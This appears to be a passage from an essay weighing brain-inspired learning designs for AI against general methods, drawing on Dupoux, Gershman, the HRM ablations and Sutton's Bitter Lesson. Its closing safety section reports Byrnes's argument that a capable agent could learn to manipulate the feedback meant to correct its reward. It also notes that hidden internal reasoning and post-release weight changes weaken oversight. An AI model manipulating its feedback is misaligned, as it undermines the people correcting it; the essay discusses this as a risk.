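$A_0$ and $B_0$ are the two learning systems at birth, and $A_K$ and $B_K$ are those systems at the end of life. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the agent did over its whole life, so the search is for the $\phi$ that minimizes it. People would still have to design $\mathcal{L}$ and the simulated worlds.

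The main difficulty is the amount of simulation required, because each simulated life gives the outer search only one result. Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of lives, each with millions of pieces of data to learn from, which comes to at least a trillion pieces in total. They suggest starting with simple, predictable worlds and gradually making them harder. Some parts of the proposal already work separately, such as game-playing programs that combine a learned model of the game with planning, but nobody has built the whole system. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learning with a broad scope is probably decades away.

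Dupoux and colleagues distinguish Systems A and B by where the data comes from, so the two don't correspond to deliberate learning and learning by trial and error. Either system can involve fast or slow thinking. An infant can get used to human faces by observation without deliberate thought, while someone who watches an experiment and reasons about what caused the result is also learning by observation. A player can learn from her own shots by forming a habit or by planning what to change. Building Systems A and B would therefore not by itself give a machine separate systems for basketball and mathematics.

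### How to tell which approach works better

Both approaches use meta-learning, since the outer search in the three-system design is also a slow process that produces a faster learner. They differ in how much the designer specifies in advance. Dupoux and colleagues require separate systems and a controller that stays fixed during the agent's life, whereas a single network has to develop any such division during training.

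If the single-network approach is right, an agent with enough varied training should learn, without a separate controller, when to watch and when to act. It should do worst in situations unlike those in training. If the three-system approach is right, a controller that responds to uncertainty should help most in those situations, because rising uncertainty can be a sign of trouble even when the cause is new to the agent.

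An experiment could compare agents in simulated rooms. Each room has four switches, one of which opens the door. An agent can use its turn to try a switch or to watch another character try one. If it tries untested switches at random, it will find the right one in 2.5 tries on average. If the other character knows the right switch, watching once is enough.

One agent would be a single network trained on thousands of rooms. Another would have separate systems for observation and action, with a fixed controller that switches between them when uncertainty rises. A third would have the same two systems but a controller that keeps learning, to show whether fixing the controller matters. All three would need the same number of weights, the same experience and the same amount of computing, including any used by the outer search.

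In the training rooms, the other character would be either always reliable or always unreliable. In the test rooms, it would choose correctly at first and then wrongly as the right switch changed from door to door. A good learner would notice that copying no longer worked and go back to trying switches itself. The researchers would count how many doors each agent failed to open before it changed its approach. They could also clear each agent's activity and current input, then return it to a familiar room to see what it had kept.

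If the single network changed its approach as quickly as the others, even in the new situation, a separate controller would be unnecessary for this kind of task. If it did so only in familiar situations, that would be evidence for building one in. If it caught up only after much more training, a controller would save experience and computing but would not be essential. The memory test could have a different result, since an agent might switch well between watching and acting but still remember nothing about the room.

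## What are the arguments for and against taking the brain as a guide?

Nobody has yet run an experiment like the one with the switches, so people arguing for or against copying the brain rely mostly on the history of AI and on what today's models can do.

### The only working example

An intelligent machine could be designed in a vast number of ways, and probably very few would work. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue that engineers should therefore look closely at the human brain, the only proof so far that this kind of intelligence is possible. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, where his three co-authors also worked.

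Hassabis and colleagues think neuroscience can supply new ideas and help engineers decide which existing ideas deserve more work. If an algorithm does badly in a machine but turns out to be central to how the brain works, it is probably worth another try. Hassabis and colleagues want to know what problem a brain system solves and by what procedure. They don't want engineers to copy neurons in detail, and they call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement".

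People can learn a lot from very little data. Someone who sees a single handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet can recognise it in other people's handwriting. A 13-year-old has learned from far less language than large language models train on, so it must be possible to learn from much less text.

However, the comparison leaves out everything the child has seen and touched, as well as what evolution supplied before birth. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) stresses that animals are born with most of the skills they need or can pick them up quickly. It concludes that engineers should study the circuits evolution produced, to save themselves much of the search for good designs.

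A sceptic could argue that if people learn quickly because evolution prepared their brains over hundreds of millions of years, copying the brain's learning rules without that preparation might achieve little. Pretraining also seems to work as a different kind of preparation, since pretrained language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their input.

Brains also use very little energy. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to Zador and colleagues. A brain running on 20 watts would take about 5,700 years to use that much. They attribute part of the difference to the brain's feedback connections and part to its hardware. For example, a typical neuron in the cortex may fire less than once a second and uses little energy in between. This efficiency is a good reason to design different chips, but it gives little evidence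 about whether a machine needs separate learning systems for habits and facts.

### What AI has borrowed before

Zador and colleagues call neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. Two of their main examples are reinforcement learning and convolutional networks, which came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s. The Harvard neuroscientist Samuel Gershman argued in 2024 that neuroscience has contributed less to AI than people often say.

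A convolutional network slides a small filter, such as a detector for vertical edges, across a whole image. The idea goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found cells in the visual cortex of cats that each responded to light in one small part of the scene. But Gershman points out that these cells differed in the size and shape of the area they responded to, while a convolutional network uses the same filter everywhere.

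Engineers took the idea of local detectors from the brain, then made it practical by ignoring how the detectors vary. A filter five pixels square fits into an image 28 pixels square in $24\times24=576$ positions. A network that uses the same filter in every position has 25 weights to learn, while one with a separate filter for each position has 14,400.

The history of reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Temporal-difference learning is the method behind the earlier formula that compares one moment with the next. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to research on animal conditioning, particularly second-order conditioning. Suppose a dog has learned that a bell means food, so the bell has a value of 1. The experimenter then repeatedly switches on a light just before the bell, without giving any food, and the dog starts responding to the light.

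The simplest formula for learning from reward can't explain this, because the reward after the light is always 0 and so the light's value stays at 0. Temporal-difference learning also counts the value of what comes next. With $\gamma=1$, the error when the bell follows the light is

$$r+\gamma V_{\text{bell}}-V_{\text{light}}=0+1-0=1$$

so the light gains value from the bell.

Gershman replies that if findings about animals had been enough to suggest temporal-difference learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto would have had the algorithm in 1981. They published a model of conditioning that year and another in 1990, based on largely the same findings, but only the second used temporal-difference learning. In between, they and others had worked out more clearly what problem a learner faces when it tries to predict future rewards. The dopamine recordings that fit the algorithm so well came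 after the 1990 model.

This shows that the findings weren't enough by themselves, but they could still have helped. The need to explain second-order conditioning ruled out the simplest algorithm. Animal psychology probably helped define the problem and provided a way to test solutions. Research on the brain itself mainly provided confirmation afterwards.

It is also unclear how much credit neuroscience deserves for experience replay. Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of the hippocampus directly inspired the use of replay in DeepMind's Atari agent, but Long-Ji Lin had used it in machine learning three years before McClelland and colleagues published their theory of complementary learning systems.

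Gershman objects more generally that nobody can discover an algorithm just by looking at a brain. Researchers have to know what they are looking for, and their ideas often come from other fields. For example, neuroscientists took information theory from communications engineering to describe how neurons encode what an animal sees.

Doya used categories from machine learning when he assigned supervised, reinforcement and unsupervised learning to three parts of the brain. It is therefore not very surprising that the brain, described this way, seems to have the same kinds of learning as machines.

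The comparison still has some value, though, because the brain can fail to match the algorithm. Temporal-difference learning predicts that dopamine neurons will go quiet when an expected reward fails to arrive. They do, but they could easily have done something else. Gershman thinks that when engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find signs of it in the brain, it is a good clue that the engineers are on the right track. This is close to the second use that Hassabis and colleagues see for neuroscience, so the two sides mainly disagree about how often the brain supplies the original idea.

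### A brain-inspired model taken apart

Historical arguments about credit are hard to settle because nobody can test how machine learning would have developed in the 1980s without the animal experiments. With a recent model, researchers can remove the brain-inspired part and test how the model performs without it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a small network, HRM, based on the idea that higher areas of the brain work slowly and guide faster, lower ones. HRM has a slow part for planning and a fast part for details:

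$$z_L\leftarrow f_L(z_L,\,z_H,\,x),\qquad z_H\leftarrow f_H(z_H,\,z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle, and $z_L$ and $z_H$ are the activity of the fast and slow parts. In the standard version, the fast part runs twice and then the slow part runs once, and two of these cycles make a round. An outer loop feeds the result back in for up to 16 rounds, so HRM can run its two parts a total of $6\times16=96$ times before it answers. During training, it receives a correction after every round.

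HRM has only 27 million weights. Wang and colleagues tested it on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3% of the puzzles, while o3-mini-high, a much larger OpenAI model of the time, solved 34.5%.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, then examined HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On puzzles that had never been public, HRM scored 32%, which is still impressive for such a small model. But when the researchers replaced the fast and slow parts with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's. Some of that gap may be because HRM uses more computing.

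The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both had only one round to answer.

HRM is also weaker evidence for learning from little data than it first seems. Its roughly 1,000 training tasks included the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers. The researchers created up to 1,000 variants of each task by rotating it, flipping it or changing its colours. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31%, so it had learned most of what it needed from those puzzles rather than from similar ones.

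To answer a puzzle, HRM receives the new grid and a label for the puzzle, but not the example pairs. It can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't seen in training, whereas a person can attempt a new puzzle right after looking at a few examples.

Defenders of HRM could argue that the outer loop also has a biological justification. Wang and colleagues compare repeated refinement to the brain's feedback connections, and the correction after each round to brain rhythms that control when learning happens. But ARC Prize notes that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, had a similar loop. If engineers already had the idea, the comparison with the brain adds little. Gershman warns that inspiration this loose can become empty, and almost any successful design resembles the brain in some respect.

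In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) later simplified and improved HRM. She used one tiny network for both roles and explained those roles without reference to biology. One set of activations holds the current answer, and the other holds the intermediate working. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.4% on very hard Sudokus, where HRM scored 55.0%. With two separate networks, the new model's Sudoku score fell to 82.4%.

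One of HRM's more brain-like features turned out to hurt performance badly. To save memory, HRM traces errors back through only the last step of each part. Wang and colleagues defended this shortcut partly because a brain could plausibly do the same. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put the shortcut into the simpler model, its Sudoku score dropped from 87.4% to 56.5%, the largest loss from any change in the comparison.

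The case against separate parts is slightly weaker than this suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared one shared network with two separate ones that had the same total number of weights. The shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, the separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku and a simulation called the Game of Life, and they did almost equally well on arithmetic.

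The best reply comes from HRM's developers. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-weight language model with the fast and slow design. They used about 40 billion different tokens, while some of the models they compared it with had trained on trillions. They also changed what the model learned to predict and how it read questions. Comparing four models trained with the same amount of computing lets us see how much each change helped on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

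| Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, predicting questions and answers | 40.6% |
| The same, predicting only the answers | 47.7% |
| The same, with each word of a question able to draw on the words after it | 53.2% |
| HRM design with both changes | 60.7% |

The two changes unrelated to fast and slow thinking added 12.6 points, and the HRM design added another 7.6. The team also compared HRM with larger transformers and other looped designs, and the next best model after HRM scored 56.7%. The design seems to help with language, but other models had written many of the answers in the training data, so the experiment is weaker evidence about learning efficiently from scratch.

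There may also be a simple engineering reason for having two parts. Each step of HRM runs only half of its weights, so it takes less computing. At a smaller size, a model with one shared network did about as well as HRM but took twice as much computing.

Even if the two parts are useful, HRM doesn't test the idea of separate learning systems, because both parts learn from the same error signal by the same method. The parts work at different speeds, which copies an aspect of how the brain processes information, but HRM copies very little of how the brain learns.

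### Is a learning rule built-in knowledge?

Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, is also known for warning against building too much human insight into machines. The central claim of his essay "The Bitter Lesson", as quoted by Michael Nielsen, is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, for example, programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat those that relied more on human ideas about strategy. Karpathy (2025) writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* that researchers at leading AI companies treat the essay almost as scripture and often judge an idea by whether it will benefit from more computing power.

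Convolutional networks are a good example of what Sutton had in mind. They assume that a useful pattern can appear anywhere in an image. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a transformer that made hardly any such assumptions. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but it matched or beat them after training on about 300 million, so the built-in assumption was no longer necessary with that much data.

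General methods that use more computation could outperform separate learning systems, as they did hand-coded chess strategy. But a learning rule, unlike chess strategy, contains no facts about the task. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" recommends building in methods that can discover things, and reinforcement learning is one such method. Building in two or three of these methods instead of one doesn't obviously conflict with that recommendation.

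A more useful test is how much a design depends on assumptions about the tasks. Mixing old examples with new ones works in much the same way for birds, video games and languages, so it should remain useful as models grow. A program that sent every movement to one learner and every maths problem to another would depend on its designer having divided the tasks correctly, and the free throw example shows how easily a designer could divide them wrongly. Dupoux and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using an evolution-like search to set the rules of their controller.

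Sutton doesn't think language models follow his advice. TBPN Digest's *andrej karpathy weighs in on whether llms are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports his objection that human choices shape them at every stage, from the text they train on to the design of their rewards. He would rather have agents that learn from their own experience, driven partly by curiosity, and keep learning while in use, which is roughly how he thinks animals learn. So he still takes animals as a guide, even though he rejects built-in human knowledge.

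### What evolution supplied

Karpathy agrees with Sutton that language models aren't the product of one clean algorithm, and that AI researchers may be spending too much effort on improving what already works and too little on looking for alternatives. But he doesn't think animals support Sutton's plan. The blog post *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026) quotes him as saying that an algorithm that learned everything from scratch would be incredible, but "that's certainly not what animals do". A newborn zebra can run because it inherits much of that ability through evolution.

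Karpathy is also not persuaded by AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Go is a closed game with fixed rules, so success there is weak evidence about learning in the open world. Language models did not evolve, but they are trained on an enormous amount of human text, which gives reinforcement learning something to start from.

Text and evolution supply different things, though. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, or roughly 750 megabytes in total. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so the genome holds less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per synapse. It must therefore contain compact instructions rather than a list of synaptic strengths, such as which kinds of cell connect, which experiences are rewarding and how synapses change.

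A language model begins its reinforcement learning with far more specific knowledge than any newborn animal has, but it may lack some of the general machinery for learning that evolution had to rely on. That is a reason to study the brain's learning rules even if Karpathy is right that animals are a poor model for training from scratch. On the other hand, training on text has already produced in-context learning, a general way of learning that nobody designed, so engineers can't assume that a machine lacks an ability just because they didn't build it in.

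### What today's models can do without it

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The models behind such results learned largely by prediction and reinforcement learning, so models trained this way can produce important new mathematics.

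In arguing for copying animals, Zador and colleagues predicted that most of the work towards general AI would lie in matching animals' perception and movement, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. They proposed tests such as whether an artificial beaver could build a dam like a real one. Language models reached research mathematics without first matching animals in these abilities, which is a problem for the prediction, though it may still hold for robots.

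The proofs don't show that today's learning algorithms are enough for everything. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make many attempts and throw away the failures. The model also needs to prove a theorem only once, and it doesn't have to remember how. Someone learning a new job gets vaguer feedback and has to remember what she has learned for months.

Research outside mathematics is more like that job. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

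The results don't show whether this comes from the lack of a brain-like way to learn. Relying on a first attempt is a problem with how a model works on a task, and it might or might not come from how the model's weights change. A reward for an original idea is also harder to write than one for a correct proof, so the same algorithm might do better with better feedback. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Performance on this kind of work can evidently vary a lot without any known difference in the basic kinds of learning.

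The case for a new learning algorithm would be stronger if a weakness remained after more training with good feedback, then disappeared when engineers added the algorithm. The most plausible candidate is the lack of continual learning. Karpathy told Patel that this was one reason AI agents couldn't yet replace human workers. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that agents capable of replacing workers were not about to arrive in 2025, but pointed out that coding agents were already very good at using tools. Models can therefore be useful without continual learning, although its absence limits what they can do.

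### Safety

Taking the brain as a guide could also affect how easily people can control AI systems. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns almost everything from scratch and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that provides inborn drives. These drives determine what the learning part is rewarded for. They include hunger, pain and, he thinks, the roots of compassion.

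An engineer who copied only the learning part would still have to decide what the machine should find rewarding. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write a reward that would reliably give a very capable agent decent motives. In 2025, he raised this objection to Sutton and David Silver's proposal for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Silver and Sutton had suggested that user feedback could correct a bad reward over time. Byrnes replied that a sufficiently capable agent could learn to manipulate the feedback.

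Byrnes thinks language models are different because they get much of their behaviour from imitating people. If he is right, the danger comes mostly from replacing imitation with learning from reward, as Sutton wants to do. Adding replay or consolidation to a language model wouldn't raise the same problem, but if its weights keep changing after release, the model may stop behaving as it did when its developers tested it.

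Some brain-inspired designs also make a model's reasoning harder to follow. Wang and colleagues call written step-by-step reasoning "a crutch" and want HRM to reason internally, as they believe the brain does. The HRM-Text team removed long written reasoning from its training data for a similar reason. This can make answers shorter, but it leaves people with no written steps to inspect when an answer is wrong.

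An agent's mistaken lessons are easier to correct when they are stored in a file than in the model's weights. Most agents today use a file, so someone can read it and delete a mistake. Zou's agent recorded plausible errors as facts, and a person who knew the truth could have found and corrected them. Developers can't directly read or delete a lesson in the weights, so they have to find it by testing the model's behaviour and remove it by further training.

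But people who can read a lesson may still not understand its effects. Agrawal and colleagues found a prompt of stray facts that looked harmless but ruined a model's accuracy on competition maths.
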